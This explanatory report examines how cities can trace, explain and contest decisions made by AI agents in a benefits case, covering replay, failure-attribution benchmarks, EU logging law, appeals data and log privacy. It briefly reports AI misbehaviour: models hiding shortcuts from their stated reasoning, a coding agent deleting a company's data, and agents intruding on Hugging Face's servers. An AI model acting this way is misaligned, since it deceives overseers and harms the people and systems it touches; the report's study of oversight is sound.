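A complete trace shows that the intake agent treated monthly pay as weekly, but not why it did so. Reconstruction recovers the sequence of events, while explanation identifies what caused a step's result. Explanation is much harder for a language model than for an older scoring system. A fixed formula gives the same score to the same inputs, so investigators can rerun it, changing one input at a time to see which change alters the result.

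A language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. It writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word from a list of probabilities, and most systems make that choice partly at random. Answers can still vary with the randomness switched off, because servers process several requests together and the size of the group can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. This alters the rounding errors, which occasionally changes a word, and the texts diverge from there. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and received 80 different texts.

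An agent's behaviour can also vary because a search returns different documents or a tool returns a different result. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same system can produce substantially different traces for the same task. By March, the vendor may also have withdrawn the model that read the payslip in January.

Investigators can remove some of this variation by giving the agent the saved documents and tool results from the trace instead of fetching new ones. This also prevents the replay from cancelling another real transfer. But a correct answer on the rerun does not rule out an agent error in the original run. If the agent misreads this kind of payslip 2% of the time, the chance that 20 reruns are all correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

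Replay is more useful when testers repeat the run many times and vary the input. Suppose the agent misreads the payslip in 30 of 100 reruns, but in none of 100 when testers move the word "monthly" next to the amount. The layout is then a likely cause, and the city can recheck other payslips with the same layout. This explains a type of error, though it still cannot establish what happened inside the model on 12 January.

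### The model's own account of its reasons

An agent's later explanation of its decision is new text, generated largely from the same transcript the investigators can read. This applies to what the coding agent wrote after the PocketOS deletion, which Crane called a confession. If the vendor has replaced the model since January, the explanation would come from a model that never handled the claim.

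Reasons that a model writes at the time of a decision are somewhat better evidence, but they can leave out what mattered. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the right answer to every example question was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Those were early models, but in Google's training run with the accidental penalty, a much newer model also came to leave a larger share of its shortcuts unmentioned.

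The city should save the written reasoning and use it to find leads. If the intake agent wrote in January that the payslip lacked a pay period, the investigators can check this against the image. They would find that the agent was wrong and might suspect that it had received a cropped copy, but the agent's statement alone would not prove this.

### Automatic searches for the decisive error

A person can easily read the cleaner's trace, but an agent's task may run to more than a hundred steps. Researchers have therefore developed automatic methods for finding the step that caused a failure, which they usually take to be the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and continued from there.

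Two steps in the benefits case arguably fit this definition. The claim would have succeeded if the intake agent had read the payslip correctly, or if the eligibility agent had referred the sudden rise in income to someone who could see the payslip. The definition selects the misreading because it came earlier. That helps a developer with debugging, but it should not settle who is responsible. The missing check may be the more serious fault, since it would let other mistakes through.

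In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent can act many times in a trace. This partly explains why finding the agent is easier, since a method that picks the wrong step may still pick one by the right agent.

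Results improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model work out which steps used information from which earlier steps, list possible errors, follow the effects of each to the end of the task, and then choose the decisive error. In one Who&When case, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. Step 12 retrieved a correct table, step 16 left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error. With its best language model, it identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of Who&When cases and the decisive step in 52.7%.

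Much of this came from the links between steps. When the researchers withheld the links showing how errors spread but kept the same list of candidate steps, the share of correct steps fell to 40.2%. This suggests that recording such links during the work, as PROV allows, would also help investigators, although the experiment did not test that.

Jin and colleagues instead trained a small model to rank steps using a language model's internal activity. The table shows how often each method ranked the right step first. TraceElephant and Who&When Pro are newer benchmarks of the same kind as Who&When. The figure for guessing on all of Who&When is a weighted average of the two rows above it.

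| Test set | Random guess | DeFA | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 16.4% | – | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 5.8% | – | 33.3% |
| Who&When, all | 13.0% | 52.7% | 41.6% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6% | – | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9% | – | 27.0% |
| Who&When Pro, text | 25.7% | 80.3% | 91.4% |

The high scores on Who&When Pro are probably a poor guide to what the city could expect. Random guesses are right about a quarter of the time on this benchmark, which means that its traces are mostly short. ReCast was also trained on other cases from the benchmark, and the two methods were tested on different subsets of it. The benchmark also includes errors that researchers inserted on purpose. *BLADE* (2026), which tests another method on it, first removes data that reveal where those errors are.

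Length is a bigger problem. On Who&When traces of 33 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. These methods are therefore better at producing a shortlist than at identifying a single step. On the Captain-Agent traces, ReCast's first choice was right in 35.7% of cases, while its top five included the right step in 78.0%. Reading five steps instead of a hundred saves an investigator a lot of time, but they should remember that about a fifth of the lists don't include the right one.

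All these tests also begin with a task already known to have failed. In the benefits case, the city would have no reason to run a search until the cleaner complained.

### The tracing delay in July 2026

Investigators also have to find the right trace before they can analyse it. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion to trace it to OpenAI's own agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials on 19 July, and the resulting investigation connected the company's agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had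 affected its own data.

The delay was nine days, counting from 11 July, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI appears to have found the answer through an alert about its own systems, rather than by tracing the victim's evidence back to an agent.

A bank or a tenant who notices a wrong cancellation starts with a payment reference and a date. The city should test whether its staff can use these to find the trace. Testers could pick 100 past transfers, give staff only the bank's reference for each, and require them to find the complete trace within an hour in at least 95 cases. Even a system with excellent logs can fail this test if they don't include the bank's reference.

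### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of the eligibility agent has to decide whether its logs should include the text of a prompt or the image of a payslip.

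Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers for the logs they control. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period, and banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Six months is a short time to keep the logs of a benefits decision. If the city deletes January's logs in July and a court reviews the refusal in September, the court will have no logs from which to reconstruct the decision. The phrase about the system's purpose arguably requires the city to keep them at least until the time for appeals has passed, but the Act does not say so directly. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. Five years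 later, an investigator might therefore be able to learn how the eligibility agent was supposed to work but not how it handled the cleaner's claim.

The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and the intake agent, where this mistake happened, may fall outside that category. The city could then have a complete, lawful log showing that the eligibility agent correctly applied the rules to €3,900, but no record of where that figure came from. The city should therefore require the vendor by contract to log the intake agent's work, and the contract should specify what the logs must contain, how long they must be kept and the city's right to export them.

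More detail should come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use with a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 was still unfinished, having just reached its final draft, and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage when national bodies comment.

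Providers will have about half a year to adapt their logs to the new European standards if both planned dates hold. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 for the European edition of the international standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 for the companion standard. The logging duties for benefits systems begin on 2 December 2027. The city is buying its agents before then, so it should specify the contents of a trace now.

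## Contestability and the correction of decisions

The trace of the cleaner's claim shows that the intake agent misread a payslip, but nobody has a reason to open the trace until the cleaner objects. The cleaner cannot see it, may not know that software read the payslip, and still has to pay the rent. The procedure for challenging the refusal therefore has to start with the city's letter. It also has to continue after the cleaner gets the money back, because the agent may have misread other people's payslips.

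### From the refusal letter to the corrected fault

Hirsbrunner and Kleemann's *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises a model by Lyons and colleagues in which a person learns of the decision and of the right to contest it, receives an explanation, and can then start a review. If the cleaner's review succeeds, it should also lead to a remedy and a search for the same fault in other claims.

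| Step | What the people affected need | What the system must support |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter that arrives before the rent is due and explains that software assessed the claim and how to object | A delay between the refusal and the cancellation |
| Reasons | The recorded income, where it came from and the rule that applied | A letter that takes these details from the trace |
| New facts | A way to send the payslip again and point out that the pay is monthly | An income field that staff can correct, with the old value kept on record |
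| Independent review | A reviewer who did not approve the refusal | Access to the full trace and the power to change the result |
| Remedy | The missing rent, any late fees and a correct record | A new transfer and the same correction in all three departments |
| Correction elsewhere | The same help for tenants who never complained | A search for every claim with the same fault |

The letter has to give the real reasons for the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns against explanations that an agency composes afterwards to discourage appeals, and adds that officials' explanations have the same weakness. A language model given only the fact that the city refused the claim can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. The software should copy the figure and the rule from the trace and use the model, at most, to simplify the wording.

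The fault that caused the original error can also affect new facts submitted to correct it. If the intake agent reads the payslip a second time, it may well misread it again, so the form should ask the cleaner to enter the amount and the pay period separately.

The review differs from an escalation because the claimant requests it, and it should go ahead however confident the agent is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a duty to respond to substantial points and a non-waivable right for reviewers to access the record. A city that buys its agents needs to secure that access in the contract. It should also keep paying the rent while the challenge is open, because the cleaner may otherwise lose their home, while the city can recover a few weeks' rent later.

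Offices most easily neglect the last step. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which campaigns for patients in the US, cites the board chair of a nursing home association who helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays and win every time. The chair is not a neutral witness, because nursing homes earn money from these stays. But when a person wins 12 appeals in a row, the appeals are reversing each decision without correcting whatever keeps producing them. In the benefits case, the city should use its traces to find and reopen the other refusals that relied on a misreading. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also proposes that organisations publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed.

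### Individual appeal or a say in the design

Alfrink (2024), in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, defines contestability as openness and responsiveness to dispute, which covers much more than appeals. In 2022, Alfrink and colleagues at Delft drew on published research to assemble a framework of five features that a system can have and six practices for the people who build and run it. The examples here apply it to the city:

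| Element | Example in the benefits case |
|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second program checks each refusal and sends disagreements to a person |
| Feature: interactive control over automated decisions | A caseworker can correct the income and rerun the assessment |
| Feature: explanations of system behaviour | The letter gives the figure, its source and the rule |
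| Feature: human review and intervention requests | A form or phone call starts a review |
| Feature: tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | Tenants' groups can inspect error rates and test reports |
| Practice: safeguards before development | The city assesses possible harm before it buys the agents |
| Practice: "agonistic" development, which treats conflict as useful | Claimants and officials argue over what should count as income |
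| Practice: quality assurance during development | Testers include weekly and monthly payslips |
| Practice: quality assurance after deployment | Staff use successful appeals to look for faults |
| Practice: risk mitigation | Caseworkers and claimants learn what the agents get wrong |
| Practice: third-party oversight | An outside body audits refusals |

The framework comes from a literature review that did not test it in practice, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that any of these elements works.

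Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to justify starting a review. They treat whether to use a system at all as a separate question, because answering it for the whole population requires different information and often expertise that claimants lack.

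In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what makes a system safe, so developers need ways for the people affected to shape the safety criteria. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann describe a similar position held by the legal scholar Almada, who wants people to be able to contest design choices before the system does any harm.

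The disagreement is partly about words, since the two approaches correct different faults. An appeal can correct a misread payslip that no one at a design workshop would have predicted. But someone who objects that the income rule treats a month of Christmas overtime as regular income needs a say in the design, because a reviewer normally has to apply the rule as it stands.

In Amsterdam, cars with cameras read number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. According to Alfrink, the city realised only after it had started using the system that some circumstances, such as unloading at the kerb, might justify an exemption. It then added human review of every suspected violation and a website where drivers can view the images and object. The city could probably have learned of the problem beforehand by consulting parcel couriers.

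Even a right to individual appeal can offer little protection. Kaminski and Urban, as summarised by Hirsbrunner and Kleemann, distinguish rules that fix deadlines and formal requirements in advance from standards that only grant a right to contest. They also distinguish laws that only set up a procedure from laws that define the grounds on which a person can win. A fixed deadline for the city's answer and an explicit right to a decision based on the correct income would serve the cleaner best.

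### What decision subjects need and find fair

Research on contestability often relies on experts' views of what affected people need. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, asked people directly about a system that detects illegal holiday rentals and another that approves loans. The holiday rental interviews suggested that contesting a decision is cooperative work. People's ability to do it depended on their dealings with front-line officials and on support from third parties. Offering only an online form, with no phone number, would therefore remove some of the help people use to understand a decision.

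A crowdsourced experiment then varied explanations, human oversight and the chance to appeal. Explanations and appeals improved people's views of how fair the information and the procedure were, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. A later study did find that human intervention had a positive effect. Judgements of fairness also depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from. Yurrita Semperena recommends treating human intervention as more than having a person make the final decision.

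These studies measured perceptions, which are a poor guide to whether a procedure corrects mistakes. The city could probably make its refusals seem fairer by adding an appeal form, even if nobody read the appeals.

An explanation of a single result may also leave out what people want to dispute. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) proposes that organisations also explain why they developed and deployed the system. The cleaner mainly needs to see the figure of €3,900, but a tenants' organisation might want to know why the city lets one agent pass files to another without a check.

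### Counterfactual explanations

A popular way to explain an automated decision is to describe the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. If *x* stands for the recorded facts and *f* for the decision rule, the software looks for altered facts *x′* that solve:

minimise distance(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Suppose the income limit for housing support is €2,000 a month for one person, plus €500 for each additional household member. The city has recorded that the cleaner lives alone and earns €3,900. The claim would have succeeded if the income had been €1,900 lower, or if four more people had lived in the household, which would raise the limit to €4,000.

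The designers' choice of distance measure determines which change is smaller. If they count €1,000 of income as equal to one person, the income change has a distance of 1.9 and the household change a distance of 4, so the software reports the income change. If they count €250 as equal to one person, the income distance rises to 7.6 and the software reports the household change instead.

This choice affects whether the cleaner discovers the wrong figure. "You would have qualified with an income of €2,000 instead of €3,900" reveals it, while the equally true "You would have qualified if five people lived in your home" does not. An organisation that wants to avoid challenges can pick the less useful explanation, a practice that Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call "explanation hacking".

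Counterfactuals became popular as a way to provide recourse, which means helping people get a better result next time. Recourse treats the decision as correct and tells the applicant what to change, whereas someone who wants to contest a decision assumes it is wrong.

A counterfactual cannot show that the recorded data are correct, because the software calculates it from those data. It also cannot show that the rule is lawful. If the law excludes child benefit from income but the eligibility agent counts it, every counterfactual will accurately describe an unlawful rule.

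Discrimination is also hard to detect with counterfactual explanations. An explanation meant for recourse leaves out race and sex because applicants cannot act on them, yet those are the features a person needs to vary to detect discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject someone who would have succeeded only as both white and male, so changing one characteristic at a time would miss the discrimination. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of changes to check. Even the right counterfactual may need further evidence. Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder, challenged employers' use of personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have led to an interview would have helped Behm, but Behm would still have had to show that the disorder caused the low score and had no bearing on the job.

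Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a more general limit on what counterfactuals can show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose one of two nearly identical applicants is approved and the other rejected, and everyone agrees that they should have got the same result. At least one result is wrong, but it may be the approval. A counterfactual can therefore reveal that there is an error in a rejected applicant's case or a similar one without showing that the rejection was wrong.

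They propose three kinds of evidence that give an organisation reason, by its own standards, to reverse a decision:

- The recorded facts are wrong, and the correct ones would change the result.
- The system ignored a fact that would have outweighed the others, such as saved drafts that show a student accused of cheating wrote the essay.
- Equally good models disagree about the case.

The last kind applies to systems that learn from data. Suppose developers train 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, and 70 refuse a loan while 30 approve it. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever answer is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting this case wrong. That is a good reason to review a refusal, but it does not establish that the refusal was wrong, since the 70 may be right.

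To use the first kind, people need to see their recorded data and test alternatives. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting them ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, and Huang and Grote suggest something similar. The cleaner could enter €900 a month, see the claim succeed and attach the payslip as proof. The city could build this cheaply because the eligibility agent's rule is simple.

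### Legal rights to explanation and challenge

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would more likely rely on an authorising law, which must contain its own safeguards.

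The word "solely" leaves a gap, because the city could argue that a person made the decision when Caseworker 31 approved the cleaner's cancellation after nine seconds. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. By the same reasoning, the eligibility agent's assessment might count as an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always adopt it. This would extend the ruling, which concerned a score that one company supplied to another.

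A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but providing a complex formula is not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

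The court thus accepted something close to a counterfactual as a possible explanation. Because counterfactuals are limited, a company could meet this duty and still leave the customer unable to tell whether the decision was wrong. The cleaner's simplest right is older and applies whether or not a person made the decision. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people demand the correction of inaccurate personal data, but correcting the cleaner's income does not by itself reopen the refusal.

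Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. It applies to most uses listed in Annex III, including benefits. People who believe that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article creates no right to a review, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to such an explanation. Its starting date is also disputable, because the 2026 regulation postponed the chapter containing the rules that define high-risk systems, but not Article 86 itself. Claimants may therefore not be able to rely on the article before December 2027.

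The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, changing a general restriction on significant automated decisions into a general permission with safeguards. The change took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make these decisions on most legal grounds, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". That wording should make it harder for organisations to pass off an approval that takes seconds as human review, but courts and regulators still have to work out what is meaningful.

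### Governments that can see their AI before people can challenge it

A law can also require an agency to do something without letting anyone demand it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, examine this difference in US state governments. The title uses the economist Amartya Sen's terms for official rules and the bodies that run them (*niti*) and what people actually get out of them (*nyaya*). The researchers ask four questions of any policy: who is affected, what harm does the government track, where can a person complain, and who has the authority to correct the decision?

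Researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. AI models helped to code the documents, while people judged each provision's legal force. By September 2026, state agencies had to keep inventories of their AI systems and have oversight teams. They also had to notify people whom AI might affect, but the policy requiring this notice stated that it created no enforceable right. A roadmap from July 2026 recommended a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027 and staff to handle concerns by the end of 2027. The researchers found nothing in force that gave people an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision.

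Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first governance". It arises because a governor can order agencies to list their systems, whereas enforceable rights need legislation and a complaints office needs staff. Rights that depend on an executive document are also easy to withdraw. A 2024 US federal memorandum required notice and a way to opt out, but its 2025 replacement dropped both while keeping the inventories.

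Benefits claimants in North Carolina can already appeal to a county hearing, a state hearing and then a court, and they can see their case file. That may be enough to correct a misread payslip, because the wage is wrong whether a person or an AI system recorded it. An AI-specific right would help more with faults that the case file does not reveal, since a person who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to ask about it.

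The researchers also describe a risk they call "legitimacy before protection": inventories and a published plan may build public trust, and legislators may then see less need for enforceable rights. They present this as a hypothesis. The roadmap's dates provide a way to test it. If the benefits disclosure reaches claimants in March 2027 and directs them to an appeal, the state was probably building its protections in stages. If officials instead cite the roadmap as a reason to wait, the worry was justified. The interviews included no residents who had faced an AI-assisted decision.

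Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, entitles consumers to notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

### Medicare Advantage and the appeals nobody makes

People with a firm right to appeal rarely use it. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve treatment in advance.

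KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

The success rate of appeals measures errors only among the denials that people appeal. Suppose, in round numbers, that people appeal 12% of 1,000 denials and win 80% of those appeals. They win 96 of 120 appeals, which reverses 9.6% of all denials. Nobody has reviewed the other 880, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6%, if all 880 were right, to 97.6%, if all were wrong. People may appeal mainly when their case is strong, which would make the remaining denials more likely to be right. But others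 may give up because they are too ill, and their cases could be just as strong.

The 9.6% is only a rough guide to errors, because insurers may reverse a denial after receiving a missing document. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for reversals. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's public quality rating can fall if the reviewer overturns the denial. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to reverse the denials that people do appeal.

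The same analysis gives figures from the inspector general of the US health department for care after a hospital stay. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that led to approval | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
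| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The success rate of appeals ranges from 36% to 95%, but the share of all denials that insurers reversed hardly varies. The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how many people got a remedy.

The newest figures, for 2025, don't allow the same calculation because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Since these figures cover only large insurers and non-urgent requests, the fall from 81% to 67% may not reflect any real change. Insurers overturned a smaller share of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care (47%) and in the federal insurance marketplace (43%),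 where no independent review follows automatically. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more carefully at the first appeal.

None of these figures separates denials involving AI from other denials, and federal reporting rules do not require insurers to do so. The closest data are for one contractor, naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. The report does not establish whether software made or influenced those denials.

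The Gilmer Mirror's *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* reports that class actions accuse insurers of using AI to wrongly withhold treatment. One, filed against UnitedHealth in 2023, alleges that a naviHealth algorithm has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it has this same selection problem. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Past denials are also a risky source of training data. Michelle Mello, co-author of a Stanford study, warns that an AI trained on a bad human system could reproduce its mistakes or make them worse.

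Expert review of denials avoids the selection problem because it does not depend on who appeals. APTA (2022), the US physical therapists' association, reports that reviewers for the inspector general judged 13% of prior authorisation denials to be errors. That is far below 80%, but the review is several years old and its definition of error was stricter than being overturned on appeal.

### Measuring access, delay and remedy

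The city can apply the same method to its own refusals. Suppose that of 1,000 refusals, claimants challenge 120 and win 96. A reviewer then checks a random 100 of the 880 that nobody challenged and finds 10 errors. This suggests about 88 errors among the 880, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43 to 155. If every successful challenge corrected a real error, the appeal procedure caught about half of all wrong refusals, and possibly as few as 38%.

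| What to measure | Calculation | Why the usual figure misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of wrong refusals that claimants challenge, by language and type of claim | A low number of appeals can mean good decisions or a form that nobody can find |
| Delay | Days from the objection until the money arrives, including the slowest tenth of cases | The date of the new decision comes before the payment |
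| Remedy | Share of successful claimants who recover the full amount, including late fees | "Overturned" can include partial reversals |
| Correction | Share of other claims with the same fault that the city repairs without a complaint | A success rate covers only people who appealed |

An average or median can hide long waits. If the city settles 60 challenges in 5 days and 40 in 60 days, the median is 5 days, although two in five claimants wait two months. The city should publish the number of cases alongside each percentage. KFF points out that an insurer reporting 0% of denials overturned may have rejected every appeal or received none.

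Correction is the hardest of these to measure in ordinary work, because nobody knows how many claims share a fault. In a seeded test, that number is known. Testers could plant 20 wrongful refusals in a copy of the claims system, all caused by the same faulty prompt but with different payslips, and challenge only one. They would count how many of the other 19 the staff find and correct, and how long it takes. The city might require staff to correct all 19 within ten working days and restore the right amount in each case.

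## How the five properties support and obstruct one another

The tests described so far mostly measure one property at a time. In daily use the properties depend on one another, so a slow monitor delays even the fastest stop. They also conflict, as when the detailed records that help the cleaner win an appeal expose the private affairs of claimants and staff.

### What each property depends on

| Property | Depends on | In the benefits case |
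|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | Visibility | Nobody can order a stop to cancellations that nobody has noticed |
| Escalation | Traceability | The caseworker needs the payslip beside the extracted figure |
| Contestability | Traceability | The reviewer has to find out where the €3,900 came from |
| Contestability | Interruptibility | A pause before the cancellation leaves time to object |
| Traceability | Visibility | Investigators do not look for the logs of an agent they have never heard of |
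| Visibility | Traceability and contestability | Alerts draw on logged events, and complaints reveal faults that monitors miss |

A stop is timely only if a person or a monitor notices the harm early, although payment caps and holding periods can allow more time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to run monitoring and alerts on their audit data. In such a system, events missing from the audit data cannot trigger an alert.

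Escalation needs evidence that does not come from the agent under review. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a person who sees only the agent's own summary may miss the same things the agent missed. The same applies to a second AI model, even one built by a different company, if it checks the intake agent's file without opening the payslip.

The cleaner could win an appeal without a record of the agent's actions, because the payslip proves the wage. A tenant whose document the agent lost has no such proof and depends on the city's records. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving affected people an identifier for the action, which the city could print on the refusal letter.

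No appeal can fully repair an irreversible act. If the landlord evicts the claimant during the review, the city can repay the rent but cannot give back the flat. The pause before a cancellation should therefore last long enough for the claimant to receive the letter and answer it.

### The chance that the whole chain works

Suppose the city's monitor sees a harmful act with probability 0.9, the software escalates it with probability 0.8, and staff stop it in time with probability 0.7:

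0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

The chain works about 50% of the time, even though each step works at least 70% of the time. Raising the weakest step to 90% would bring the total to 65%, while raising the strongest to 100% would bring it only to 56%. Much of that difference is because the weakest step has more room to improve. Improving the weakest step by 10 percentage points would bring the total to 58%, compared with 56% for the same gain at the strongest, so the city should also compare what each improvement costs.

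Multiplying the three figures assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. If the city measured each rate separately on all harmful acts, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It would be 70% if every step failed on the same difficult claims, and 40% if each step failed on different ones.

### Detailed logs and the privacy of claimants

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete agent log is a high-value target because it can contain the full task, personal data and details of access rights. Its suggested protections include encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long the log is kept.

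If the city sends a trace to its vendor for debugging, removing the names may destroy evidence of the fault and still leave the person identifiable. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 240 synthetic tasks, 210 of them with a planted fault. In one task, the software should have returned 64 records belonging to one customer but returned 16 of another customer's. A repair program received the trace and tried to correct the fault.

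With the full trace, all 210 faulty tasks ended with the right output. With ordinary redaction, which replaces anything that looks like an email address or account number, 140 did. An automated search still identified the right customer in 225 of the 240 redacted traces, because identifying details remained elsewhere, such as in encoded notifications.

Two other methods preserved all 210 correct outputs, and the same search identified nobody with either. One replaced each identity with a pseudonym that stayed the same within a task, and the other reported only the result of a comparison, such as "none of these records belongs to the requested customer". A separately written repair program succeeded on all 42 faulty tasks with pseudonyms and on 39 with comparisons.

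The search looked only for the kinds of identifier the pseudonyms were designed to cover, so this is a favourable test. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify 97 of the 240 customers under every method. Removing certain counts from the comparison version prevented this without reducing the original program's repairs.

In the cleaner's case, the city could tell the vendor that the recorded income was 52/12 times the amount on the payslip. That points to a weekly-to-monthly conversion without revealing the wage or the name. Redaction matters less when the only question is which agent wrote a passage. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) found that replacing names and contact details barely affected the answer in most of its set-ups.

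Tamper-evident logs create a further problem because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system that hashes the complete details of an action before removing anything. The permanent log receives only the hash and the details that a rule needs. For instance, a rule on whether an agent may email outside the company needs the recipient's domain but not the full address. So far the system has run only in private pilots, and it relies on the customer's own software to hash the true details.

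With this arrangement, the city could delete the payslip once the time for appeals had passed and keep the chain intact. The city should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could discover a wage by hashing every plausible amount and looking for a match.

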